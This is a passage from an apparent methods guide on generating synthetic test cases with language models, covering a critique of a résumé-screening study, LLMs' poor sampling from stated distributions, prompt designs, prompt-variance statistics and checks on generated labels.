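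The favoured system asked each of the five models to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical a résumé was of each grade. It combined the median ratings with the base rates and chose the action with the lowest expected loss. If the models disagreed and a phone screen was expected to save more than its $150 price, the system ordered one. To simulate the screen, Amin drew a score at random from a distribution for the applicant's true grade, and GPT-4o wrote a recruiter's notes to fit the score. The five models then rated the notes as they had rated the résumé.

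The main baseline was a single GPT-4o prompt that scored each résumé from 0 to 10, with an interview for anyone who scored 7 or more. Over 1,000 résumés, it cost $856,000. Lowering the cut-off to 6.2, the best value on 200 other résumés, reduced the cost to $782,000. A majority vote of the five models cost $698,000. The favoured system cost $562,000, which is $294,000 (34%) less than the main baseline.

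### What the design settled in advance

Experience alone separates qualified applicants from clear rejects. Clear rejects have at most two years, and both qualified grades have at least two, so rejecting everyone with less than two years never loses a qualified applicant. Amin's distributions and losses imply that interviewing everybody with at least 14 months' experience and rejecting the rest would cost about $680,000 on average, which is less than the reported cost of any of the rivals, including the vote of five models. The population also includes nobody who has ten years' experience but can't do the job, although catching such people is one reason to read résumés carefully.

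In this population, a preference for elite universities is largely correct, because an applicant's chance of belonging to one of the two qualified grades rises from 10% to 36% with an elite degree. It is therefore odd that Amin lists this preference as a known bias of GPT-4o that combining models is supposed to remove.

The favoured system also had information that its rivals lacked. Its prompts described each grade in detail, using phrases that closely follow the tables behind the résumés, such as "less than 1 year relevant experience" for clear rejects. The single-score prompt defined only 10 as a definite strong hire and 0 as a definite reject.

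The favoured system also started from the exact proportions used to generate the applicants. Without them, it cost $794,000 and lost its lead over a single GPT-4o prompt with a tuned cut-off, which cost $782,000. Amin calls the use of the right base rates "prior correction" and counts the saving as a benefit of the method, but any system could use those rates. Approximate rates also helped, with a cost of $638,000 when the system started from 50, 30, 15 and 5%. A model that reports only a probability can be corrected for a wrong base rate if one knows which rate it assumed, by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Amin argues that such a model cannot be corrected, but concedes this point in an appendix.

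The value of the phone screens depends on the table of phone scores, which Amin attributes to unpublished data from partner companies. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of being interview grade and a 90% chance of being a clear reject. Without a call, rejection has the lower expected loss, at $2,000. In Amin's table, interview-grade applicants do well 60% of the time, middling 30% and badly 10%, while the figures for clear rejects are 0, 10 and 90%. With these odds, a call that costs $150 cuts the expected loss to $425, a saving of $1,575. If the odds were instead 20, 50 and 30% for interview-grade applicants and 10, 40 and 50% for clear rejects, the saving would be only $275. The experiment doesn't test which odds are closer to the truth.

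Amin also drew the phone score from the grade alone. The favoured system makes the same assumption, that the résumé and the call are independent once the grade is known, so the simulation could not show what happens when the assumption fails. In reality, a fluent and confident person may both write a better résumé and do better on the phone than an equally able colleague.

The three recruiters' majority verdict matched 89 of 100 labels, but the check included few qualified applicants, where the losses are largest. Its sample followed the base rates, so it contained 65 clear rejects, 25 phone-screen candidates, 8 interview candidates and only 2 strong hires. The recruiters could have disagreed with the labels of all ten qualified applicants and still matched 89 overall. Twenty-five résumés from each grade would have been a much better sample. Amin did hide the labels from the recruiters. In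 *Building Interpretable Feature Representations*, a 2026 paper on matching résumés to vacancies, a model's labels agreed with 924 of 927 values that recruiters recorded, but the recruiters had seen the deployed system's prediction before they recorded anything.

### Figures that cannot all be right

The phone-screen grade describes the state of the evidence rather than the applicant, which creates a problem with the reported costs. After a call, the employer still has to reject or interview the applicant. In Amin's table, each of these actions costs at least $2,500 for an applicant of this grade. There were 250 such applicants, so no system could have cost less than $625,000, yet the reported cost of the favoured system is $562,000. If a phone screen can instead be the final action, phoning all 1,000 applicants and stopping there would cost at most $300,000, less than any system in the test.

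Other figures conflict too. Amin reports that the favoured system phoned 142 interview-grade applicants, but the population had only 80. Amin also counts a phone screen as the only correct action for the phone-screen grade, so a version that never phones anyone can be right about at most 75% of applicants, yet its reported accuracy is 78.9%.

The reported 95% interval for the total of $562,000 is ±$16,000, which is less than the cost of one missed strong hire and too narrow even for sampling noise. The loss on each applicant is either at most $300 or at least $2,500, so with an average of $562 the interval must be at least ±$44,000, whatever the pattern of mistakes. Amin computed the interval by resampling the same 1,000 résumés, a method that accounts only for sampling noise and not for uncertainty about the base rates, the feature tables, the losses and the phone scores.

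Amin also measured how far interview rates differed between demographic groups. The largest gap fell from 22.1 to 5.2 percentage points. Amin calls this a 45% reduction in the abstract, but the correct figure is 76%, which appears elsewhere in the paper. Amin says in one place that the new gap complies with a legal limit of 4 points and in another that it slightly exceeds the limit.

### Amin's defence of synthetic data

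Amin acknowledges that generated résumés may have fewer typing errors and tidier structure than real ones, that GPT-4o might recognise its own writing, and that the résumés on which the recruiters disagreed with the labels may be ambiguous rather than mislabelled. Amin argues that the 89% agreement and the large differences in cost between methods still suggest that such data are good enough for controlled experiments.

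The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the recruiters graded the résumés with the same definitions that the favoured system used. A match shows only that the résumé fits the definition. The large cost differences provide no support, because a population built around clues that one system is designed to use will produce large differences whether or not it resembles real applicants.

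A controlled experiment is still sound when the systems differ in only one respect. Amin's best such comparison replaced the five models with GPT-4o alone and kept everything else the same, which raised the cost from $562,000 to $688,000. That would be fair evidence that combining models helps on these résumés. The headline comparison of $856,000 with $562,000 changes the number of models, the base rates, the definitions, the use of losses and the phone screens at once, so it can't show which of these changes an employer should copy. Because the accounts contain contradictions, neither comparison should carry much weight until someone reruns the test, and Amin's link to the code is still a placeholder.

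### Credentials, ability and what recruiters see

Amin calls the grade the applicant's "true quality" in the prompts, but defines it mostly by credentials. A strong hire has an elite degree or at least five years at a leading company, rare skills, or well-known open-source work. Résumés list these things, so the state is hardly hidden. Good results show that a screener can recover credentials from a text written to display them. Whether it can also find people who would do the job well depends on how closely credentials follow ability.

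Recruiters who read real résumés agree much less than Amin's did. The usual measure is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Amin's three recruiters reached 0.79. In an experiment on Aline Lerner's blog, people involved in hiring judged real engineering résumés and reached only 0.13. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three annotators decided whether the candidate matched the job in each of 61 pairs. All three agreed on 25 pairs, and kappa was 0.167. The difference is too large to ignore, although some of it arises because Amin's recruiters had detailed definitions to apply and many of their applicants were obviously unsuitable.

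A recruiter may also judge the same résumé differently the second time. Kickresume, a company that helps people write résumés, asked recruiters to judge more than 12,000 pairs of résumés and job advertisements, and showed them some résumés twice. According to Employee Benefit News' *Recruiters are choosing resumes more randomly than you think*, the study used six recruiters, and a candidate whom a recruiter had judged a good fit had only a 40% chance of being chosen again.

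Such disagreement has two possible explanations, which call for different changes to a simulation. If recruiters mean different things by "qualified", the tester needs a sharper definition of the state. If résumés reveal little about ability, the tester needs feature distributions that overlap much more than Amin's. Some evidence suggests that résumés do reveal little. Ross Clennett (2024) reports on a study that compared nearly 2,200 evaluations by recruiters of over 1,000 engineers' résumés with the engineers' results in mock technical interviews. The recruiters' judgments were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

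Language models can't easily replace the recruiters. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a study of 736 real applicants in which GPT-4's ratings correlated only weakly with recruiters' ratings. Models' judgements also differ from each other. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) used three models to set the right answers for a résumé test, and their final judgements differed on 39% of the résumés.

If a hidden state is meant to represent ability, the tester should define it by something measured separately from the résumé, such as a work test or a supervisor's rating after a year. A work test given to a random sample of applicants is better, because supervisors rate only the people the firm hired. The tester could then build the feature tables by taking a few hundred real résumés matched to such results and counting how often each feature occurs among able and less able people.

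In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) count one applicant as better than another only if the first has every relevant qualification the second has and at least one more. They use no scale of quality, and they regard human ratings as a poor baseline because recruiters make mistakes and have biases. From each of 186 real job advertisements, they extracted the required and preferred qualifications, then had language models write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They made a weaker version by removing some of the required qualifications and a stronger one by adding some of the preferred ones. The screener sees two versions and picks one or declines to choose. They also reworded some résumés without changing the qualifications, to see whether the screener would treat the two versions as equal.

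This design needs no base rates and no opinion about how much a degree is worth. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and found minor errors in four. After they removed those and filtered out trivial edits, no model's score changed by more than 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, chose the better applicant in 96% of pairs. A screener that often fails such a test has a clear defect, but Castleman and colleagues warn that passing doesn't prove that it works in practice. The test doesn't cover whether a better degree outweighs three more years of experience, and employers with real shortlists have to make that kind of comparison all the time.

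## Writing the generation prompt and drawing the samples

Once the tester has settled the states, their frequencies and the feature tables, a language model turns each case into text. The tester won't get a fair sample of patients or applicants by writing one prompt that names the state and asks for a typical case, then sending it a thousand times. The replies will differ in wording, but they won't contain each kind of case in the proportion found among real people.

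Asking for a "typical" message causes part of the problem. In the earlier triage example, 70% of urgent messages contained the phrase "chest pain". A typical urgent message therefore contains it, and a model that follows the prompt exactly will include it every time. If four other features also each appear in 70% of urgent messages, and all five are independent, the most typical message has all five, but only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of urgent messages do.

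### Asking for a random case

Asking for a random case instead of a typical one helps less than one might expect. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The output is therefore random, but the cases match a population only if the model's probabilities match the population's frequencies.

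Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. They made 200 separate calls and got A every time. When they swapped the percentages, the answer switched to B, so the model used the instruction only to pick the likelier answer. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52%.

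Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the token probabilities more even, barely helps. At temperature T, the odds between the two most likely tokens are e^(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between the model's scores for them. On some of Jang and colleagues' targets, the gap exceeded 14. A gap of 14 means odds of 1.2 million to one at the usual temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting available. To get odds of 70 to 30, the tester would need T = 14 / ln(70/30), or about 17. Gu, De and colleagues (*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, 2026) tried temperatures of up to 10 on models that allow them. The draws still failed the statistical tests, and many replies no longer contained a usable answer.

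Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, one draw per call. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the other passed on one. When a single call asked for all 1,000 draws, the best model passed on six distributions and the median model on one. Asking for a list works somewhat better because the model can take account of the draws it has already written. But when Zhao and colleagues varied the list length for two of the models, the lists matched the target less closely as they grew beyond 1,000 draws. Lists also have their own patterns. In one that Gu and colleagues collected, the values repeated every ten draws.

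Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to writing synthetic cases. They asked six models to describe a person wearing a coat, and the prompt gave the distributions that sex, ethnicity, height and coat colour should follow. The target standard deviation for height was 10 cm, but the models produced values from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, although the target was 20%. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, although the prompt asked for seven colours in equal shares.

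Newer models have the same fault. Gu and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. In 1,024 calls, it picked the third server 70% of the time, the second 30%, and the other two almost never. Anyone can test a later model in a few minutes by asking it, in 200 calls, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%.

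### Where the fault comes from

Much of the gap between a model's draws and the target distribution comes from *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the two at each stage of OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every intermediate version. The average distance was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences between answers, and 0.44 after a last round of reinforcement learning. More training of the ordinary kind did not widen the gap in Qwen2.5. A version trained on trillions of extra tokens, many of them code, had a distance of 0.17, against 0.20 for the original and 0.54 for the version trained to follow instructions.

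Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the decline to preference data. People who rate answers tend to favour familiar text, so training on their ratings makes a model more likely to give the most conventional answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues found a similar decline in a Mistral model whose developers describe no training on preferences. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the chat format's markers, which separate the user's words from the assistant's, also make replies to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures.

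Using a model from before post-training only partly solves the problem. Jang and colleagues tested three such models, which did better than their instruction-trained versions, but all three failed on both targets that had five unequal options.

### Describing a distribution instead of sampling it

Although GPT-4o answered A every time, it could write down "70% A, 30% B". Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for one draw per call across five targets, including step-by-step reasoning and showing the model examples. The average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as probabilities or as a list of examples, the average distance was 0.03.

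The prompt stated these targets, so the model could describe them by doing little more than copying. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to supply the distribution itself. Its answers were a distance of 0.22 from the real survey results when it described the public's answers, and 0.46 when it simulated 100 respondents one at a time. The second distance was larger partly because 57% of the simulated respondents that the researchers checked gave the same answer to a question in all 50 repeat calls.

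Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, is based on this difference. VentureBeat quotes the sentence that a user adds to the prompt: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." The method produces more varied answers than repeating a prompt, but the probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with asking for many answers in one call. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions, and the version with probabilities covered 87%. In other comparisons the two were about equal.

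For test cases, a model's ability to describe distributions is most useful for filling gaps in the feature tables. If nobody has data on how many heart-attack patients mention nausea, the tester can ask a model for a percentage and enter it in the table, marked as a guess. The distance of 0.22 on ordinary survey questions suggests how wrong such guesses may be.

### Attempts to train the fault away

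Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models on requests for random numbers from known distributions. On distributions left out of training, the error fell by a median factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but some got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

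Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning to train a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model answered each prompt 64 times, and training rewarded answers that appeared less often than they should have and penalised those that appeared too often. This removed 79% of the excess error on most of the training distributions, but only 36% on types of distribution not seen in training. Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to future work because their method needs a list of every possible outcome. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce more varied solutions on demand in mathematics and coding, where the aim is to find more correct answers rather than to match a population.

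*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes the most relevant attempt for a tester, which trains models on what people wrote. It measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical, or by their average similarity, and divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 1 means that the model varies as much as people do, a higher ratio means that it repeats itself too much, and a lower one means that it varies more than people do. For the coats that Zhao and colleagues collected, the chance that two colours match should be 1/7, or 14%. For GPT-4o it was 38%, a ratio of 2.7, which is what fewer than three equally common colours would give.

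Skobelev and colleagues tested four models on answers to three social surveys. Three of the models began with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and training on enough real answers brought all four close to 1. On solutions to programming tasks, the models began with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, and training moved them towards 1 from both sides. The models that began below 1 were too varied, so more variety is not always better. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove a good match, since a model could repeat the wrong answers as often as people repeat the right ones. The larger obstacle is that this training needs many real texts with known states, and most testers use simulation because they have few.

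### Drawing the case before calling the model

Until models can sample reliably, the tester should draw each case with an ordinary random number generator and use the model only to put it into words. For a triage message, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw the state. If half the cases should be urgent, take a random number between 0 and 1 and call the case urgent if the number is below 0.5. Say the number is 0.31, so this case is urgent.
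2. Draw each feature from the table for that state. The phrase "chest pain" appears in 70% of urgent messages. The next number is 0.83, which is above 0.7, so this patient doesn't use the phrase. Age, other symptoms and the time since they began come from their own tables.
3. Draw the manner of writing in the same way: length, the order of the facts, the number of spelling mistakes, how worried the patient sounds, and which facts the patient leaves out.
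4. Write the results into the prompt as plain instructions, such as "the patient is 58" or "mention the nausea last". No probabilities should remain in the prompt.
5. Call the model once for each case. Store the text with its state, its features, the versions of the prompt and the model, and the *seed*, the number that started the random number generator, so that anyone can repeat the draw.

The tester's own script should draw the random numbers. When Gu and colleagues let models write and run code to draw them, the code usually set no seed, and the environment that ran it returned the same values each time. The values varied only when the prompt told the model to seed the generator from the clock and the model did so. However, Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more could correctly convert a random number supplied in the prompt into draws from uniform and bell-shaped distributions.

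Amin drew the features this way but not the writing style. Asking for varied styles can't add much variety when each résumé comes from a separate call that has no access to the other 999.

### Leaving the state out of the prompt

The tester also has to decide whether the prompt should name the state at all. Suppose it doesn't, and the model sees only the features, f. Write t(f|s) for the tester's table and g(x|f) for how often the model writes text x when given those features. Then

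q(x|s) = Σ_f t(f|s) g(x|f)

The state affects the text only through the features. In Blackwell's terms, the features are sufficient for the text, so no reader can make better decisions from the generated messages than from the feature list. If "chest pain" is the only feature in the table, the best possible error rate on the messages is 30%, as in the earlier triage example. If the prompt also says that the patient is urgent, g depends on s as well, so the model can add other clues that make the task easier by an amount the test's designer did not set.

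Those clues can include the name of the state itself. Suppose that 50% of real heart-attack messages contain the words "heart attack", but 80% of generated ones do because the prompt used them. A triage tool that looked only for those words would catch 80% of generated cases but only 50% of real ones. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, checked for this kind of leak after six models had written patent texts for given technical categories. The texts were meant as training data for classifiers, and for one classifier at least 86% of the benefit remained when they masked the category names or removed them from the instructions. Leaked names are a greater risk in testing, because the system under test may react to exactly those words.

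When the prompt omits the state, a test built from a short table of features may be harder than real work, because real messages contain clues that no table lists. The labels are still correct even when a heart-attack patient's message sounds like indigestion, because the tester drew the features from the distribution for that state.

### What the prompt leaves to the model

Drawing the features outside the model fixes only the distribution of those features. The model still determines whatever the prompt doesn't mention, and its texts will tend to have the same tone, present details in the same order and emphasize the same ones.

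The effect can be large. Suppose that 30% of urgent patients mention their main symptom last, after a paragraph about something else, and that a triage tool misses 40% of those messages but only 5% of the others. Its real miss rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%. If the language model puts the main symptom last in only 2% of messages, the measured rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.7%. If the tester instead chooses the symptom's position at random, putting it last 30% of the time, the measured rate rises to the correct 15.5%. But the tester can only do this for features they think of, and they won't think of all of them. Baldelli and colleagues make the same point about their own problem, that a random number generator can't choose among valid outputs when nobody can list them in advance.

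Rewording the prompt from call to call restores some of the missing variety. On the opinion questions, Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description in the prompt. The distance from the real survey fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The simulated Democrats and Republicans also differed in the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%, so the extra variety wasn't just noise. On open-ended questions, paraphrasing alone made the answers much more varied. Changing only spaces and punctuation did almost nothing in either test. Rewording takes almost no effort, so a tester should do it, but it still leaves the answers a long way from the human distribution.

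### Five prompts for one patient

The table shows five ways to get a message from a 58-year-old woman who is having a heart attack. She has felt tightness for 40 minutes, feels sick and blames her dinner.

| Prompt design | What the model receives | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| State label only | "Write a message from a patient having a heart attack" | Everything else, including age and symptoms |
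| Label plus sampled features | The label, her age, the tightness, the nausea and the dinner | Tone, order and any extra clues that the label suggests |
| Persona | A retired bus driver who hates to bother doctors | How her character affects what she reports |
| Real examples | Three messages from real heart-attack patients and a request for another | How far to depart from the examples |
| Executed program | Nothing, or finished sentences to smooth | Little or nothing |

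Prompting with the label alone is the weakest design, because the samples collapse onto a typical case and the text leaks the label. It is only good enough to show whether a failure can happen at all. Adding sampled features to the prompt sets the frequencies of the features the tester has listed, and removing the label at the same time stops the leak.

The best evidence for structured features comes from simulated psychiatric patients. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of turning the same 30 clinical cases into patients, all played by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. In one version, the model received the raw case notes and an instruction to play the patient. In the other, it received a profile from a system called PsyCPG, with a life story, personality traits that the system samples, and a list of facts, each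 marked with when the patient should reveal it: unprompted, when the subject comes up, only if asked directly, or only after some reluctance. The model doesn't see the name of the diagnosis. Two psychology experts interviewed the patients without knowing which version they were interviewing.

| | Raw case notes | Structured profile |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with any error | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
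| Artificial way of speaking | 12 | 2 |
| Revealed too much | 11 | 3 |
| Unsupported facts | 2 | 1 |
| Expert's first diagnosis matched the case | 24 | 29 |

The fall from 16 to 4 is too large to put down to chance. Most of it concerned how the patients talked and how much they revealed, which a bare prompt leaves to the model. But the study changed everything at once, so it can't show whether the life story, the traits or the rules on disclosure caused the fall. The experts also judged realism by their own sense of what patients are like, without transcripts of real patients for comparison. The better match on diagnosis is ambiguous because a model that had been given the diagnosis added details to the profiles, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave clues. An expert who gets 29 of 30 right may therefore have seen patients who are easier to diagnose than real ones.

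Personas without such a list of facts have a worse record, in part because models tend to turn them into caricatures. *Shachi* (2025) describes two measures of caricature from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues. One measures whether a reader can tell the simulated person from the model's default voice, and the other measures whether the text exaggerates the persona's traits. A good simulation scores high on the first and low on the second. In the triage example, a caricature of the bus driver would apologise in every sentence for bothering the doctor.

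In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), self-descriptions generated for Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas used more words that mark group membership, and varied less, than those for other ethnic groups. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group. A screener that can't read Spanish would appear to discriminate against Hispanic applicants at a rate that reflects how often the generator wrote in Spanish rather than how often real applicants do.

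Adding detail to a persona changes the results but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), simulated people formed social networks, and the main cause of polarisation was the instructions that the personas contained in addition to demographic labels. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) simulated the participants of 29 studies, in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs such as two versions of an app screen. The simulated and real participants' favourite designs matched in 53% of the tasks. Removing the descriptive detail from the personas, simulating individuals instead of a whole audience, or lowering the temperature made little difference. With a newer model, the favourites matched in 65% of the tasks, but the overall distributions of choices were not significantly closer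 to people's. A persona is therefore worth adding mainly when the tester has drawn its traits from data.

Real examples give the model something that no table holds, namely how patients actually write. The danger is that the output stays close to a few sources. If the tester has 200 real messages and asks for 50 paraphrases of each, the total is 10,000, but paraphrases of one message tend to get the same response from the triage tool. With a correlation of ρ between the tool's errors on paraphrases of the same message, the effective number of cases is

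10,000 / (1 + 49ρ)

which is about 390 if ρ is 0.5 and 200 if it is 1. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained classifiers on paraphrases of only 165 patents, more paraphrases made the classifiers steadily worse. It is probably better to give the model three examples of style, draw a new set of three for each call, and take the facts from the feature tables.

In the last design, a language model follows human instructions to write a program that produces the text, instead of writing the text itself. *EvolveScaler* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to build long histories, such as a household's expenses or an online order with returns, for testing how well models keep track of changes. The program generates the events, enforces rules (a refund can't exceed the payment, for instance) and prints each event as a sentence. Replaying the events gives the right answer, so no model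 has to judge what it is. Annotators checked 117 random examples and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as 2.6% at 95% confidence (using the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of cases).

Templates are the safest choice when the state depends on arithmetic or on the order of events, as when a customer-service agent must decide whether a refund is due. Sentences from templates don't sound like a customer, though. The tester can have a model reword them, but must then check that the dates and amounts haven't changed. For the heart-attack patient, where the wording is the difficult part, the best combination seems to be sampled features without a label and a changing set of real messages as examples. No experiment so far has compared all five designs against real patients' messages.

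### Treating the prompt as a source of variance

Two careful testers with the same feature tables will write different prompts and get different scores. Testing more cases from one prompt doesn't show how large that difference is. To measure it, the tester can have several people write prompts before anyone sees a score, then report the result for each prompt.

Suppose five prompts each produce 400 urgent messages, and a triage tool misses 6, 9, 5, 14 and 11% of them. The average is 9%. If the tester pools the 2,000 messages and ignores the prompts, the standard error is √(0.09 × 0.91 / 2,000), or 0.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from 7.7% to 10.3%. But the five results have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, while chance alone would give about 1.4 with 400 messages each. With K prompts and n messages for each, the variance of the average is

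σ_b² / K + σ_w² / (K × n)

where σ_b is the standard deviation between prompts and σ_w the standard deviation between messages from the same prompt. Here the variance between prompts is 3.7² − 1.4², or about 11.5, so σ_b is 3.4 points. The standard error of the average is 3.7 / √5, or 1.6 points. With only five prompts, the 95% interval is 2.8 standard errors on each side, from about 4% to 14%.

Using twenty prompts instead of five, with 100 messages from each, would reduce the standard error from 1.6 to 1.0 points without increasing the total number of messages. Drawing ten times as many messages from the same five prompts would reduce it only to 1.5.

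The choice of prompt affects comparisons between systems less, provided that both systems read the same messages. Suppose a second triage tool misses 4, 7, 4, 11 and 9% on the five prompts. Its miss rate is lower than the first tool's by 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2 percentage points, an average of 2 with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.9. The prompts differ a great deal in difficulty, but those differences affect both tools similarly.

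Results can vary even more between generators than between prompts. In the coat test, all six models received the same request, in which 49.5% of the people should have been men. The models produced shares of men of 75, 60, 32, 29, 21 and 3%, an average of 37%. Pooling all 6,000 descriptions gives a 95% interval of 36% to 38%, which excludes the target. An interval based on the spread between the models runs from 9% to 64%. That is too wide to be of much use, but it reflects how unreliable a single generator's figure is.

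A narrow spread doesn't guarantee accuracy, because generators can share a fault. The average height of the people should have been 169 cm, but the six models' averages all fell between 171.3 and 173.0 cm. The same calculation therefore gives a narrow interval, 171.7 to 173.0 cm, that excludes the correct value.

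## Checking that the text fits its state and reads like human text

Whatever the prompt, the tester ends up with a set of texts, each labeled with the state drawn for it. A text may contradict its label, for example by describing a patient who isn't urgent when the tester asked for an urgent one, or it may fit its label but not read like something a patient would write. Checking the labels comes first, because wrong labels distort the score even when the text sounds natural.

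### Rules for facts that a program can check

When the state follows from definite facts, a program can do much of the checking. *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) generated cases for START, a standard method of sorting disaster casualties into four colour-coded classes. Anyone who can walk is green. Anyone who doesn't breathe even after a rescuer opens the airway is black. Casualties are red if they start breathing only after the airway is opened, take more than 30 breaths a minute, have no pulse at the wrist, can't follow simple commands, or have skin that takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after being pressed. Everyone else is yellow.

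Hagiwara and colleagues gave these rules and a colour to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and asked it for vital signs in fixed fields and a short description. They then ran three automatic checks on each case. The first applied the START rules to the fields and compared the result with the colour in the prompt. The second flagged implausible combinations, such as a patient who can walk but has no pulse at the wrist. The third compared the description with the fields. They discarded every case that failed a check and generated more until they had 2,000 cases, 500 of each colour.

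A simple program can't apply START to prose, but it can apply it to the fields, for example by comparing a breathing rate of 32 with a limit of 30. The same design suits refunds and other decisions that depend on dates and amounts. The description remains the weak point, because the system under test receives nothing else.

*Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated whole patient records from medical reference works. It checked each section with fixed rules and a language model that looked for contradictions between sections, and it regenerated any section that failed before going on to the next. The full system scored 95.9 out of 100 for consistency, compared with 88.6 without the fixed rules, 84.9 without the model's checks, and 92.3 with a single round of checks at the end. GPT-4.1 both wrote and scored these records, so the differences between the scores are more informative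 than the scores themselves. The checks also missed some errors. One record of bacterial meningitis listed fever among the symptoms but left it out of the account of the illness, so a triage tool that read only the account would have missed an important clue.

### Blind labelling by experts

If the state is a matter of judgement, experts have to read the texts without seeing the labels, as Amin's recruiters did. For each text, they should say which state is more likely, to measure how clear the evidence is, and whether someone in the intended state could have written it, to check whether the label is wrong. They may say that a heart-attack message that sounds like indigestion is probably not urgent, but that someone having a heart attack could have written it. That message belongs in the test. A tester who throws out every text on which the experts and the label disagree will lose many of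 the cases that a triage tool is most likely to get wrong.

A low error rate per reply can still mean that many conversations contain errors. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2025) had two experts check 1,094 exchanges with patients played by GPT-4o. The experts found false or invented information in 2.8% of them. The exchanges came from 21 conversations, about 52 each, so the average conversation contained about 1.5 such errors. If the errors occurred independently, 77% of conversations would have at least one (1 − 0.972⁵²). Many of these errors won't change the patient's state, so the experts should separately record the ones that do.

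A language model can extend the experts' checks to more texts. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) describes 10,000 generated course reviews, each meant to express an opinion on one to three aspects of a course, such as its workload. A model then scored how well the text supported each intended opinion. Its verdicts agreed with human labels at a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.56. People who annotated some of the synthetic reviews confirmed more of the intended aspects where the model's score was higher.

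That is good enough to choose which texts the experts should read first, but not to estimate how many labels are wrong. If "supported" and "unsupported" were equally common, a kappa of 0.56 would mean disagreement on 22% of the items, far more than the 2 or 3% error rate a tester may be trying to measure.

### When the state is too easy to recover

A separate model can also try to recover the state from the text alone. It should be neither the generator nor the system under test, since either might share the habits that the tester wants to detect. If the model does no better than guessing from the base rates, the texts contain no evidence of their states that it can use. Aperstein and Apartsin checked for this by training a classifier on shuffled labels. It scored 0.182 out of 1 at finding the aspects in a review, compared with 0.276 when trained on the correct labels, so the texts carried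 some information about the labels, but not much.

Near-perfect recovery looks like success, but it can be a warning. Real evidence is often ambiguous, and a set of messages in which every urgent case is obvious will flatter any competent triage tool. In the earlier triage example, the best possible reader was wrong about 30% of real messages and only 10% of generated ones. When two states are equally common, the overlap between them (1 minus the total variation distance between their texts) is twice the lowest possible error rate:

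Overlap between states = 2 × lowest error rate

The overlap is therefore 60% for the real messages and 20% for the generated ones.

A tester can't use the best possible reader but can use the same imperfect one on both sources. The tester collects human messages with known states and an equal number of generated messages with the same mix of states, then trains one classifier on each set and tests it on unseen messages of the same kind. If the error rates are 28% for human messages and 6% for generated ones, the overlaps are at most 56% and 12%, and the generated task is probably much too easy. Experts can provide the same comparison without a trained classifier by labeling the state behind each message in a shuffled set of human and generated messages.

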